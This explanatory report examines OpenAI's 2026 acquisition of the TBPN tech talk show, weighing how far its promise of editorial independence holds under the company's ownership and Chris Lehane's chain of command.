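# TBPN's editorial independence under OpenAI ownership

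## What TBPN is and what OpenAI announced in April 2026

TBPN (Technology Business Programming Network) is an American talk show about technology and business that streams live for three hours every weekday. Its hosts, John Coogan and Jordi Hays, are former startup founders who broadcast from Los Angeles. On 2 April 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that it had bought the show. OpenAI promised that TBPN would keep its editorial independence, and placed the team in its Strategy organization, under chief global affairs officer Chris Lehane. TBPN regularly covers its new owner and its owner's competitors, and executives from these companies are regular guests.

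OpenAI builds large AI models and sells access to them, to the public through ChatGPT and to businesses through other tools. Its rivals in building the most advanced models include Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX. They compete for investors as well as customers. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026, a week after Anthropic and days before SpaceX was due to list, as Dina reported in *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (2026). The Business Times, in *OpenAI files for US IPO after rival Anthropic* (2026), put OpenAI's target valuation at up to $1 trillion and listed stiffer competition from Anthropic and Google among its difficulties. TBPN's viewers include many professional technology investors.

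### From weekly podcast to daily broadcast

Coogan and Hays met in 2023 through a mutual friend and began trading business ideas, including an energy drink for office workers. Both came from business rather than journalism. Black (2026) reports in *O Tech Bros, Where Art Thou?*, a Vanity Fair profile, that Coogan co-founded the meal-replacement company Soylent in 2013 and later the nicotine company Lucy, then worked at Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm. Hays founded an advertising company, Branded Native, and co-founded a financial technology startup, Party Round.

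They launched the Technology Brothers Podcast as a weekly programme in October 2024. TBPN's president, Dylan Abruscato, recalled in *Why Top Tech Titans Talk to TBPN* (Frankel, 2026) that the two men recorded it in a dark room at a private club in downtown Los Angeles. In March 2025 they renamed it TBPN and went live for three hours each weekday. A few reports give March 2025 as the launch date, but only the live version began then. Abruscato, who had worked at the live quiz app HQ Trivia, joined later in 2025.

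TBPN was an 11-person company at the time of the sale, according to the Financial Times. Two months later, Frankel put its regular daily audience at 70,000 viewers. Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026), an NPR report, lists about 345,000 followers on X and 74,000 subscribers on YouTube. These figures are modest for a daily show, but TBPN's standing comes from its audience of founders, executives and wealthy investors. "You can just count the billionaires that follow the show," Hays told Black.

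"SportsCenter" is the sports-news programme of the American network ESPN, and the comparison describes TBPN's format fairly well. The hosts sit at a desk, read out posts from X, argue about them and bring on guests live. When an AI researcher moves to another company, they cover it as ESPN would cover a player's transfer, with a "BREAKING" graphic. Defector, a sports and culture site, called this the show's funniest and most useful bit. When a guest announces that a company has raised money, somebody hits a large gong. The hosts deliberately leave jargon unexplained, and viewers can vote in polls or message them during the broadcast.

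The way the show uses its gong reflects its sympathies. On 31 July 2025, when the design-software company Figma went public, Coogan and Hays broadcast from the New York Stock Exchange and had people who had just made millions from the listing ring it. Figma's co-founder is a friend of theirs, as is the founder of a cloud-seeding company, whom they hosted that month while false rumours blamed his firm for deadly floods in Texas. Black observed that the show can treat friends in the industry gently during a scandal. The hosts had begun to hear complaints that they cheered for everything, and by late 2025 they were spending more time on the harms of technology, including job losses and psychosis linked to chatbots. Hays said then that they felt responsible for calling out big players, even ones who came on the show.

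TBPN's other attraction was its access to technology executives. TheWrap's *OpenAI Acquires Tech Talk Show TBPN in Major Move Into Media* lists among the show's guests the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Alex Karp of the data company Palantir. Zuckerberg rarely gives interviews. When OpenAI released its GPT-5 model in August 2025, its executives gave TBPN exclusive interviews of the kind technology reporters spend years requesting.

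Hays thought this worked because TBPN was neutral. He wanted it to be the "Switzerland of technology", with competing companies often on the same episode, unlike the media arms of venture capital firms, which he thought end up promoting the firm's investments. In a profile published a few months before the sale, he told Black that he couldn't "imagine any acquisition scenario that doesn't make the content worse." In 2025 he had told The Information, a technology news site, that the pair could raise perhaps $15 million within an hour and that the money would "destroy us". Before the sale, then, Hays saw a danger in having an owner, but he may have changed his mind when OpenAI made its offer, and his remarks prove nothing about the show since April.

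### Coogan and Altman

Coogan knew Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, long before the show began. On the day of the announcement, he wrote on X that Altman "funded my first company in 2013", referring to Soylent, in a post that CTV News quoted. Coogan said on air that he had known Altman for about thirteen years. He also recalled that the first deal he came across at Founders Fund was OpenAI's funding round in late 2022, after the release of ChatGPT.

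Hays seems to have got to know Altman later. In his statement for the announcement, he mentioned "getting to know Sam and the OpenAI team" over the previous year of covering them. Altman had appeared on the programme several times, most recently in February 2026, and called it his favourite technology show.

TBPN had a mild conflict of interest before OpenAI owned any of it, because one host was covering a man who had backed him at the start of his career. Viewers who trusted the show in 2025 did so despite this conflict.

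### The announcement of 2 April

On a Thursday in April 2026, Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications, announced the purchase of TBPN in a message to staff, which OpenAI published the same day under the title *OpenAI acquires TBPN*. Simo wrote that standard corporate communications did not suit OpenAI, because the company was driving a very large technological change and had a responsibility to help create a space for "a real, constructive conversation" about it. In her view, TBPN already hosted such a conversation every day, and buying it made more sense than building a copy.

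Simo then promised that the show would keep control of its programming, guests and editorial decisions, and said the purchase agreement would protect this independence. She also said the hosts' marketing ideas had impressed her, and that she looked forward to using their talent "outside of the show" to help explain AI to the public. Finally, she said TBPN would sit in the Strategy organization and report to Lehane.

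Coogan and Hays opened that day's broadcast with the story, joking about April Fools' Day the day before. Coogan told viewers, "We can say whatever we want because we're live," and added that nobody had to approve anything first. Axios reported that remark in *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN*, along with a post in which Altman said he did not expect the hosts "to go any easier on us" and would probably help with that by making the occasional stupid decision. Hays wrote on X that TBPN would stay the same, while his statement in OpenAI's announcement emphasized a move from "commentary to real impact" in how people around the world get and understand the technology.

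The purchase was odd for OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI buys TBPN, Silicon Valley's favourite tech talk show* (2026) described it as the company's first media acquisition, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Tech Talk Show TBPN in Rare Move Into Media* (2026) noted that earlier deals had mostly been a way to hire AI specialists. Weeks before, OpenAI executives had told staff to cut back on "side quests".

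Apart from the comparisons with earlier deals and the remark about side quests, all of this comes from OpenAI or the people who made the deal. The Wall Street Journal reported that TBPN would wind down its advertising business. Neither side disclosed the price. The Financial Times put it in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", citing one unnamed person with knowledge of the terms, and Frankel later gave a reported range of $100 million to $125 million. If the bottom of that range is right, OpenAI paid about $1,400 for each regular viewer, and many times the show's annual revenue. That is hard to explain by audience size, and makes more sense as a price for the particular people who watch, the hosts' skills, or both.

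Shontell's *3 reasons OpenAI buying daily tech show TBPN for hundreds of millions* (2026) reported that Simo, who made the promise, had championed the deal inside OpenAI and had been overseeing its communications department. The day after the announcement, she said she was taking medical leave. In July she gave up her full-time role, by then CEO of AGI deployment, for a part-time advisory one, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI deployment chief Fidji Simo to step down after medical leave* (2026). Any protection TBPN has must therefore rest on the agreement and the managers who remain.

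### What editorial independence means here

Editorial independence is the power of those who make a programme or publication to decide its content without direction from the owner. It doesn't depend on whether the hosts are neutral, tough or even journalists, so an enthusiast whom nobody instructs is independent in this sense. The Information reported that after the sale some journalists joked that Coogan and Hays were seldom critical enough to need editorial independence, but how friendly a show is and who decides its tone are separate questions.

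Arguments about TBPN tend to slide between three questions, and the evidence does not answer them all the same way.

One question is who is allowed to give TBPN orders. That depends on what the purchase agreement forbids, who can set the team's budget, and who can replace a host. Coogan's point that the show is live is a good answer to the worry that someone at OpenAI reviews each episode before it airs, but it leaves open what a manager could ask for before the broadcast or do after it.

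Editorial independence also depends on who has reasons to please whom. A host who gets no orders may still drop an awkward subject because of what the owner might think, and no contract can rule out this kind of self-censorship. OpenAI also has a reason not to interfere, since the show would be worth much less to it if viewers took it for a company newsletter. Evidence about money, careers and reputation can establish a motive, but not that anyone acted on it.

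Anyone can also check what goes on air, but it is hard to know what to compare it with. TBPN was giving OpenAI's executives friendly interviews in 2025, when OpenAI owned none of it, so a friendly interview in 2026 is weak evidence of an owner's influence. A change in coverage would be stronger evidence, for instance if the show passed over a damaging story about OpenAI of a kind it used to cover. But coverage could also change without any interference. Axios pointed out on the day of the sale that executives of competing companies might no longer agree to appear, which would tilt the programme towards OpenAI even if OpenAI gave no orders and neither host softened their coverage.

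## What the promise of independence covers and leaves out

Simo's promise takes up three sentences of the memo that OpenAI published. She named the three powers (programming, guests and editorial decisions) and wrote that TBPN's credibility rested on its independence and that OpenAI was "explicitly protecting" that independence in the purchase agreement. OpenAI did not publish the text of this independence clause with the announcement, so outsiders have to rely on Simo's paraphrase and on what a few other people at OpenAI and TBPN have said.

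### The three powers Simo named

Running the programming means deciding which stories the hosts cover in the three-hour show, in what order and for how long. If OpenAI launched a model one morning, Coogan and Hays could open with a chipmaker's results and cover the launch in the second hour. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI, Supposedly Tightening Its Focus on Its Core Products, Buys Tech-Industry Talk* (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of the promise, which adds control of the production schedule. That control would matter on a live daily show, because without it OpenAI could ask the hosts not to air on a day when the news was difficult for the company. Simo may have meant "programming" to include the schedule.

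The hosts' power to choose guests does not extend to OpenAI's control over its own executives' schedules. Suppose OpenAI releases a model and the hosts book Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for the same afternoon. He would probably spend some of his time explaining why Claude is better. Under Simo's wording, OpenAI has no right to cancel him or insist on Altman in his place. But it could keep Altman off any episode with Amodei on it, or give the launch interview to another programme, and the hosts would still have chosen their own guests. TBPN Digest's *OpenAI acquires TBPN in deal that preserves editorial independence* (2026), a summary of the 2 April broadcast, reports that the hosts told viewers they had turned down exclusivity deals with companies in the past. The published wording leaves them free to turn one down from OpenAI as well.

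"Editorial decisions" is the broadest and vaguest phrase. It presumably covers the questions the hosts ask, their opinions of the answers, whether a leaked memo deserves a segment, and which clips they post afterwards. But an editorial decision can conflict with an ordinary company rule. Simo wanted the hosts to help with OpenAI's communications outside the show, where they could learn about unreleased products. Companies normally forbid staff to broadcast such information, and few people would call that interference, but a host who knows that a product is late and can't mention it is leaving out news. OpenAI's plan to list its shares raises a similar problem. US securities law limits how a company may promote itself to investors before an offering, and OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably worry about the company's own daily show discussing its valuation. A careful clause would specify which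 obligation takes priority.

The promise also depends on whom "TBPN" refers to. Simo promised these powers to TBPN, and mentioned Hays, Coogan and Abruscato by name only when she welcomed them. Her use of "their" suggests that she had the present team in mind. On a very literal reading, though, TBPN would still be choosing its guests if OpenAI replaced both hosts with people from its marketing staff. She can't have meant that, and the clause itself may define "TBPN". If it doesn't, the promise protects the hosts least if OpenAI wants to replace them, which is when they would need it most.

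Simo did not say whether the hosts must tell viewers that OpenAI owns the show when they discuss OpenAI or a competitor. Under her wording, that is presumably an editorial decision, so the hosts can choose when to disclose it.

### What others have said about the clause

Lehane, who manages the part of OpenAI that TBPN joined, gave two interviews about the deal. In Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026), he said that the commitment was "built into the agreement" and argued that the show would be more effective the more independent it was. In Gold and Stelter's CNN report, *OpenAI isn’t just buying a podcast — it’s buying influence*, he also said that the contract includes guarantees. His statements support Simo's claim that the promise is backed by a contract, but they aren't independent confirmation, since both are OpenAI executives. He also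 doesn't describe any term of the clause in either interview.

Lehane also compared the purchase to news outlets that carry sponsored content and to sports teams with their own channels. These are strange comparisons for someone defending editorial independence. Sponsors usually get to approve the content they pay for, and nobody expects a football club's channel to call for the manager to be fired. Perhaps he only meant that companies have long paid for media, which is true. In the same interview, he gave Westinghouse's ownership of CBS as an example.

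Abruscato went a little further than Simo. Gold and Stelter report that he wrote on X that TBPN would keep full control over its editorial decisions and its branding. Branding would cover the name, the logo and the look of the set, so on his account OpenAI couldn't rename the programme. As TBPN's president he is likely to know what the agreement contains, but he also had good reason to reassure viewers that week.

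Altman's assurances are the loosest. He said on X that he did not expect the hosts to go easier on OpenAI. That is a prediction, so if they did go easier, he would have been wrong but OpenAI would not have broken a promise. He came closer to a promise in an interview with Axios, where he pledged editorial "independence" while praising the hosts' marketing, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Calls TBPN Hosts ‘Genius Marketers,’ Vows Editorial Independence for Tech*.

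TheWrap's *The Media Front* describes the promise as one not to interfere with topics and guests, which differs from Simo's version in a way that could matter. If an OpenAI executive called to say they would "prefer" another topic, that would be interference in the ordinary sense of the word. But the hosts could still make their own decision after the call, which is all that Simo's sentence requires. None of these accounts quotes the clause itself, so it is unclear which version it resembles. In November 2026, seven months after the sale, Everything-PR's *TBPN Explained* (2026) still listed Lehane as the person the show reports to, and noted that the parties had not disclosed the terms of the deal.

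### What an enforceable clause would have to settle

The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage is to* argues that the terms of the clause hardly matter. OpenAI pays the salaries, sets the structure and can replace staff at any time, so The Decoder sees a contradiction between promising editorial freedom and putting the show under the company's communications chief. Michigan Public pointed to the same tension more mildly, noting that Simo promised independence in the same announcement that described the purchase as part of a communications strategy.

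The Decoder is right that the owner holds the power by default, but an owner can agree to give some of it up. For example, an employer can promise in writing not to dismiss a presenter over what she says on air, even while paying her salary. So whether OpenAI's two promises contradict each other depends on details that the published statements mostly leave out.

The most important of these is who may dismiss or replace the hosts, which nobody has said. In California, where the show is based, an employer can generally dismiss someone at any time and for almost any lawful reason unless a contract provides otherwise. The Decoder's "at any time" therefore describes the default, which the clause or the hosts' employment contracts may have changed. A strong clause would let OpenAI remove a host only for serious misconduct and would give the remaining host a say in the replacement. It would also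 have to cover reassignment, because OpenAI could leave Hays in his job but fill his mornings with marketing meetings, leaving him no time to prepare for the show.

An owner that can't control a programme's content can still shrink it by cutting its budget or airtime. Simo wrote that OpenAI would help TBPN to scale, and Lehane told Semafor that the company wanted to provide the resources for it to reach more people. Neither specified a minimum budget or how long OpenAI would provide it. If the Journal's account is accurate, TBPN's control of its production schedule might stop OpenAI from cutting the show from three hours to one, but it wouldn't stop OpenAI from cutting the staff needed to produce three hours. Since the show was to wind down its advertising, it would have little income of its own to make up for any cuts.

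Simo wrote that TBPN would "continue" to make its own decisions, but she gave no end date. Buyers often agree to run an acquired business in a certain way for a fixed period, say two or three years. A clause of that length would be consistent with her statement, though readers will naturally take it to mean indefinitely. It is also unclear what happens if OpenAI moves the show out of the Strategy organization or sells it. A reorganization shouldn't affect a contract that OpenAI signed, unless the clause refers to a particular department or manager. A sale is riskier for the hosts, because a new owner would have to honour the clause only if it took on the obligation. A well-drafted agreement would forbid OpenAI to sell the show to a buyer that didn't.

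Someone also has to hear complaints. Lehane is the only person above TBPN whom Simo named, and a complaint about pressure from OpenAI could easily be about him or his staff. No outside trustee, ombudsman or editorial board appears in any of the statements above, though owners of other outlets have sometimes set these up. The agreement could send disputes to a private arbitrator, as many commercial contracts do. That would give the hosts a neutral judge but probably keep the dispute out of public view.

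It is also unknown what the hosts would get if they won their complaint. The usual remedy for a broken contract is money to cover the loss, but the loss from one dropped segment is very hard to value, particularly on a show that no longer sells advertising. The parties can avoid this problem by agreeing on a sum in advance. They could also give the hosts a right to leave with everything they are owed, or to buy the programme back. A court might order OpenAI to stop interfering, but courts are reluctant to make people keep working together after a falling-out.

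There is no sign that OpenAI or TBPN plans to publish the editorial independence clause. A stock-market listing would force OpenAI to publish its most important contracts, but the TBPN purchase is probably too small to count as one for a company of OpenAI's size. OpenAI could easily black out the price and release the page on editorial independence, so that viewers would know what counts as a breach.

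### Why an owner's promise to its own company is weak

A contract works because either side can take the other to court, which is no longer realistic once one side wholly owns the other. OpenAI can appoint and remove the directors of a company it wholly owns, and courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, expect those directors to run the business in the parent's interest. If TBPN, as a company, had a good claim against OpenAI for breaking the clause, the decision to sue would belong to people who owed their positions to OpenAI. If OpenAI has merged the show into itself, there is no separate company to bring the claim.

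Viewers probably can't enforce the promise either. An outsider can enforce a contract only if the parties intended to give outsiders that right, and agreements for the sale of a company usually exclude it explicitly.

The main reason to take the clause seriously is that the sellers may be able to enforce it themselves. Founders who sell their company normally sign the agreement, or hold rights under it, in their own names. If Coogan and Hays did so, OpenAI can't decide for them whether to sue, as it could for a subsidiary. That would make a clause in the purchase agreement considerably stronger protection than a line in a staff handbook, which OpenAI could rewrite at any time.

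How much better depends on the hosts' other contracts. Buyers often hold back part of the price, or promise bonuses, to keep founders in their jobs. Suppose, hypothetically, that each host is due another $10 million if he stays for three years. If his contract treats editorial interference as a good reason to resign with full payment, OpenAI could have to pay $20 million and lose both presenters after ordering them to drop a story, so managers would be careful. If he loses the money by resigning for any reason, he has an incentive to put up with the order. Neither OpenAI nor the hosts have said whether any such payments exist or on what terms.

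A threat to leave is also weaker if the hosts can't start again elsewhere. California doesn't enforce most noncompete agreements, but it makes an exception for people who sell their business. OpenAI could therefore lawfully have asked Coogan and Hays not to launch a rival show for some years, and a buyer paying mainly for two presenters would have had a strong reason to ask.

A further weakness is that the sellers can give up any right that belongs to them, however well the clause is drafted in their favor. Coogan and Hays could agree with OpenAI next year to soften or delete the clause, perhaps in exchange for a bigger budget, and neither side would have to tell the audience. An outside trustee with the right to veto such changes could prevent that.

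### A request to skip a lawsuit

Suppose a group of customers sues OpenAI one evening. The next morning, two hours before TBPN goes live, someone on OpenAI's communications staff messages Coogan and Hays and asks them not to do a segment on the lawsuit.

OpenAI has probably not yet broken its promise as Simo worded it, because a request leaves the decision with the hosts, but it probably has broken TheWrap's version, under which OpenAI does not interfere with topics. The request might have a respectable motive. American courts can admit an employee's statements about matters within his job as evidence against his employer, so OpenAI's lawyers would have reason to worry about two employees discussing the case for twenty minutes.

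If a manager asks the hosts to drop a segment, they can refuse and run it. To stop them, the manager would have to cut a live stream in front of the investors and founders OpenAI paid to reach.

If the request then becomes an order, it does conflict with Simo's wording, and the hosts can quote her memo in reply. But Simo has since moved to a part-time advisory role, so they would have to take the matter to Lehane. He told two news organizations that the commitment is in the contract, so it would be embarrassing for him to side with the person giving the order. If he did so anyway, the hosts would have nobody else to appeal to under the published wording. They could tell viewers on air what had happened, which may be their best option, unless their contracts require them to keep internal discussions confidential.

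OpenAI might also let the segment run and respond later. Three months later, a manager could turn down the hosts' request for two more producers, citing a tight budget. The refusal might have nothing to do with the lawsuit, and the hosts would struggle to prove a connection. Even if they could, they would have no clear breach to point to, because Simo's three powers don't include the budget.

If the hosts simply agreed, they would have made their own editorial decision, OpenAI would have kept its word as Simo phrased it, and viewers would see an ordinary show. Martin Peers of The Information thinks the promise is "irrelevant" for roughly this reason. In remarks that Gold and Stelter quote, he asked whether anyone could imagine TBPN doing a hard-hitting piece on OpenAI, and said the show was never inclined to do such work. Defector was harsher, and wrote that nothing would have to change because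 the independent TBPN was already indistinguishable from marketing.

Peers is probably right about investigations, but the hosts of a daily news show also make dozens of smaller choices. TBPN likes to cover industry drama, such as a big lawsuit against an AI company. Ten minutes of jokes and speculation about the lawsuit would hardly be hard-hitting, but OpenAI's lawyers might still want to prevent them. The clause could help the hosts in that situation, if they wanted to use it.

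## Chris Lehane and the chain of command above the show

If Coogan and Hays refuse a request from someone at OpenAI, Chris Lehane, the executive who manages TBPN, must back or overrule them. Lehane is a political strategist whose main job at the company is to influence what governments do about AI. TBPN also discusses AI policy, so he has a professional interest in its coverage.

### From the White House to OpenAI

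Lehane worked in Bill Clinton's White House in the 1990s. *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, Lapowsky's profile for the AI news site Transformer, credits him with coining the phrase "vast right-wing conspiracy" and describes his efforts to discredit Clinton's investigators during the Monica Lewinsky scandal. He later advised the environmentalist Tom Steyer and worked for Airbnb, where he fought local housing rules. In 2012 he co-wrote a book on damage control, *Masters of Disaster*, whose seventh commandment is "Respond with Overwhelming Force."

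He then set up Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry. Super PACs are American political committees that can spend unlimited money on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Fairshake helped defeat politicians hostile to crypto in 2024. Lehane now sits on the board of Coinbase, a crypto company that was one of Fairshake's major funders.

Lehane advised Altman as a consultant when OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman as chief executive in November 2023. He joined the company in early 2024 as vice president of public works, and by August he was vice president of global policy, replacing Anna Makanju, who had concentrated on winning lawmakers' goodwill. He is now chief global affairs officer, a job that includes policy, lobbying and relations with foreign governments. In January 2026 he represented OpenAI in meetings with foreign leaders at the World Economic Forum.

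In a talk at Amherst College, Lehane said that critics should not be able to take shots "without having to pay some type of price", at least by having to answer in public for their motives and backers. During the fight over OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, OpenAI subpoenaed the leaders of several nonprofits, and people who had worked with or against Lehane told Lapowsky that the company's new aggressiveness looked like his. OpenAI replied that its legal team was in charge of the subpoenas, and Lapowsky concedes that it is hard to establish Lehane's part in any particular tactic. Transformer also has a connection to that fight. Lapowsky discloses that its publisher has received money from the Future of Life Institute, which has also funded Encode, one of the groups that received a subpoena.

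TBPN could easily book one of those critics, and Lehane might dislike the episode. But nothing in the profile shows him interfering with an outlet under his management, and someone with his press experience would know how bad a story about him censoring his own show would look.

### Who ran communications after January

Hannah Wong, OpenAI's first chief communications officer, left in January 2026, and Fortune has published two different accounts of who took over. Shontell wrote in April that Simo had been overseeing the department. In November, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications*, wrote that Lehane had been leading the team since Wong's departure. OpenAI had originally planned for a vice president, Lindsey Held Bolton, to lead the team temporarily and report to Kate Rouch, the chief marketing officer, according to Axios' *OpenAI comms chief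 Hannah Wong to depart the company* (2025).

These accounts are compatible if they describe different levels of the hierarchy or different months. Lehane may have run the team while Simo supervised it, or Bolton may have run it until early April. Simo and Rouch both stepped back that week, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026), and Lehane could have taken over then, in which case Forlini's date is off by about two months. The Decoder's report on the purchase already called Lehane head of communications, which fits the first version better, though that may have been a loose description of his global affairs job. None of these reports gives a date for a handover.

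Either way, Lehane managed both TBPN and OpenAI's press staff for much of 2026. Wong's department had handled media relations, so a talk show would normally have asked it for an interview with Altman. After the sale, Lehane therefore oversaw the hosts while also having partial control over OpenAI executives' appearances.

### The Strategy organization and a manager's ordinary powers

OpenAI's announcement didn't explain what the Strategy organization does or why a talk show belongs there. The next day, Axios described Strategy as chief strategy officer Jason Kwon's organization and reported that it would also take over OpenAI's government work and OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme of partnerships with national governments.

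Kwon is therefore probably Lehane's manager, with Altman above him, but neither OpenAI nor Axios said so. Lehane was already on the executive team when he took charge of global policy, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Names Political Veteran Lehane as Head of Global Policy*, so he could also report directly to Altman. If Kwon is in the chain, one episode from 2024 is mildly encouraging. When some employees wanted to sign an open letter supporting SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed, Kwon sent staff a note encouraging them to sign if they wished, Lapowsky reports.

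OpenAI has not described Lehane's authority over the show in any detail. At most large companies, a manager in his position sets a team's goals, proposes its budget, approves new hires, recommends raises and stock grants, and reviews the work of the team's leaders. A manager can do all of this without mentioning an episode or giving an editorial order, such as to drop a particular story or invite a particular guest. Simo's promise leaves those editorial decisions to TBPN.

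Lehane could influence TBPN's coverage just by setting its goals. Suppose he asks the show to double its audience among state legislators and their staff by next summer, a reasonable request from someone who handles government relations. The hosts would still choose their own guests, but they would probably book more politicians and fewer chip founders, and spend more time on bills that OpenAI cares about. The same would happen if the only new position he approved were a producer for stories from Washington.

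Performance reviews are more personal. If Lehane scored Hays partly on how well he worked with other departments, Hays would find it hard to challenge a low score given after a segment annoyed OpenAI's researchers. Even Lehane might not be sure whether the segment was the reason.

A manager can also protect a team. If a senior researcher calls Lehane to complain about a joke on the show, Lehane decides whether Coogan and Hays hear about it, and he may well dismiss the complaint. He also has many other duties, so a small talk show may get very little of his attention.

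OpenAI's economics team has already had a similar dispute. Tom Cunningham, a researcher on the team, wrote in a farewell message that it was becoming an advocacy arm for OpenAI, according to Lapowsky. A spokesperson defended the team's "rigorous analysis" and credited Lehane with pushing to hire the company's chief economist. Lapowsky does not report that Lehane managed the team, and one departing employee's complaint doesn't establish that anyone ordered a change to a finding. Still, the case closely resembles TBPN's, because economics papers and talk shows are both of little use to OpenAI unless outsiders believe them.

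### Lehane's political work in 2026

Two weeks after the purchase, Lehane said AI companies "need to do a much better job" of talking about AI (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*). *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026), an Axios report from September, calls him OpenAI's top lobbyist and names three new hires on his team for state policy. Jessica Schumer, a daughter of the Democratic Senate leader, took the Northeast, and Caulder Harvill-Childs, a Republican who had managed public policy for Meta, took the Southeast. Thomas MacLellan was to lead work on state cyber defence.

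Lehane's published positions are specific enough for a talk show to argue about. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four California bills, including one on AI auditors and one on companion chatbots for children and teenagers. He wants large states to pass similar laws until they amount to a national standard, an approach he calls "reverse federalism". He acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the bills earlier and had changed its position because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

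In November, Lehane turned to the 2028 presidential race. *OpenAI's policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on a memo in which he compared support for a moratorium on data centres to the 2002 vote to go to war in Iraq, presumably meaning that politicians would come to regret it.

### The staff dispute over Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a super PAC that launched in August 2025 to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder. It has campaigned against candidates who want stricter AI regulation or moratoriums on data centres, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress, who had sponsored the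 RAISE Act, a state AI safety bill.

Many people at OpenAI disliked the connection. One employee told Transformer, for *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, that employees had pressed Lehane at a tense meeting in May 2026 to clarify the company's relationship with the group. On 1 June, Kwon previewed a public statement for staff, Lovely (2026) reported in Semafor's *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*. In that statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had given nothing to any super PAC, that Brockman and his wife had acted in a personal capacity, and that no outside political group spoke for it.

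Ten days later Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had no plans to give more. According to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), the couple had given $25 million, half of what Leading the Future said they would. In July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance.

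The evidence of Lehane's involvement is strongest for the PAC's founding. OpenAI's spokesperson told Transformer that he "was consulted when the PAC was getting stood up" and has no current involvement. Lapowsky also reports that the group's creators had his input and used Fairshake as their model. But she cites a report in The Information that he "provides informal advice", in the present tense. She was writing before OpenAI's June statement, so he may have stopped advising the group in between.

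Transformer reports that some people in AI policy circles believe Lehane picked Josh Vlasto, one of the two leaders of the super PAC Leading the Future. It says neither OpenAI nor the super PAC denied this when asked, but that is weak evidence, since organizations often decline to discuss such things. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, called Leading the Future Lehane's "brainchild", which goes further than the reporting does.

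OpenAI's own relationship with Leading the Future is also in dispute. Nathan Leamer, who runs an advocacy group affiliated with the super PAC, told Transformer that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project and that the corporate funders "all have a say". A spokesperson for Leading the Future denied that OpenAI had ever given money and said that the two leaders made all the decisions. Leamer may have thought of Brockman's money as OpenAI's. These accounts show that Lehane advised on the super PAC's launch, but not that he directed it in 2026.

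This story is a natural subject for a show about technology and money. If TBPN had invited Bores during his campaign, he would probably have complained about attack ads from a group that the hosts' manager had advised at its creation and that OpenAI's president had helped fund. Even if nobody at OpenAI had said anything beforehand, Coogan and Hays would have known whose work their guest was about to criticize.

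Lehane's position also makes the hosts' sincere opinions harder to recognise. They were enthusiastic about technology companies long before the sale, and they may well think a ban on new data centres is foolish. If they say so on air, viewers now have to wonder whether the opinion is the hosts' own or Lehane's.

The dispute also offers some evidence that OpenAI tolerates some open disagreement from employees and sometimes acts on it. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said that he really disliked a lot of what he had heard about Leading the Future. OpenAI had also backed a bill in Illinois to protect AI developers from liability, but when employees objected, it withdrew its backing and endorsed a much stronger bill instead. But Wolfe had many colleagues on his side, and AI researchers can easily find other jobs. Two talk-show hosts who criticized the company in front of its investors would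 be in a weaker position.

### Can an outlet report to a communications chief?

The Decoder treats it as a general rule that no outlet under a communications department is independent. It also asks why OpenAI would buy TBPN if not to influence coverage. OpenAI could have sponsored the show or started a similar programme under its own name.

One reply is that every owned outlet reports to someone. A newspaper editor usually answers to a publisher who sets her budget and can dismiss her, yet few people conclude that newspapers can't be independent. An agreement or custom limits what the publisher may ask for, and the independence clause is supposed to limit Lehane in the same way.

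That answers The Decoder's general rule, but it doesn't make Lehane a good choice, because a publisher and a communications chief want different things. Suppose TBPN broke the news that OpenAI's next model was six months late. A publisher would be pleased with the scoop and the extra viewers, while Lehane would spend the day calming investors and reporters. OpenAI presumably judges him mostly on its reputation and on new laws, and only a little on the show's success. The contract therefore has to do more to protect TBPN's independence than it would for a newspaper, where the editor and her manager both gain from a good story.

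OpenAI could have reduced this conflict without giving up ownership. For example, Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, could have approved the show's budget and left the rest to Abruscato. Friar would still want to avoid bad news about OpenAI before a stock-market listing, but managing the company's image isn't her main job.

### Brockman, Hazelbaker and the new line

The people above TBPN have changed since April. Simo left her post, which The Next Web's *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI’s number two job* ranked as the second most senior in the company, and is now a part-time adviser. Brockman took over the product organization when her leave began and now also oversees communications.

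Filling Wong's old job took most of the year. In the spring, OpenAI offered it to Jill Hazelbaker, a senior executive at Uber, who turned it down. Umoh reported in *OpenAI is facing a communications challenge* that in September the company was still deciding whether the role should report to Brockman or to the chief marketing officer, a post that was also vacant. On 3 November OpenAI announced that Hazelbaker would join in early December as chief corporate affairs officer, reporting to Brockman. A company spokesperson said the role was new and broader than an ordinary communications chief's. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Most profound shift of our lifetime’* that it includes communications, reputation, the corporate brand, social media and partnerships.

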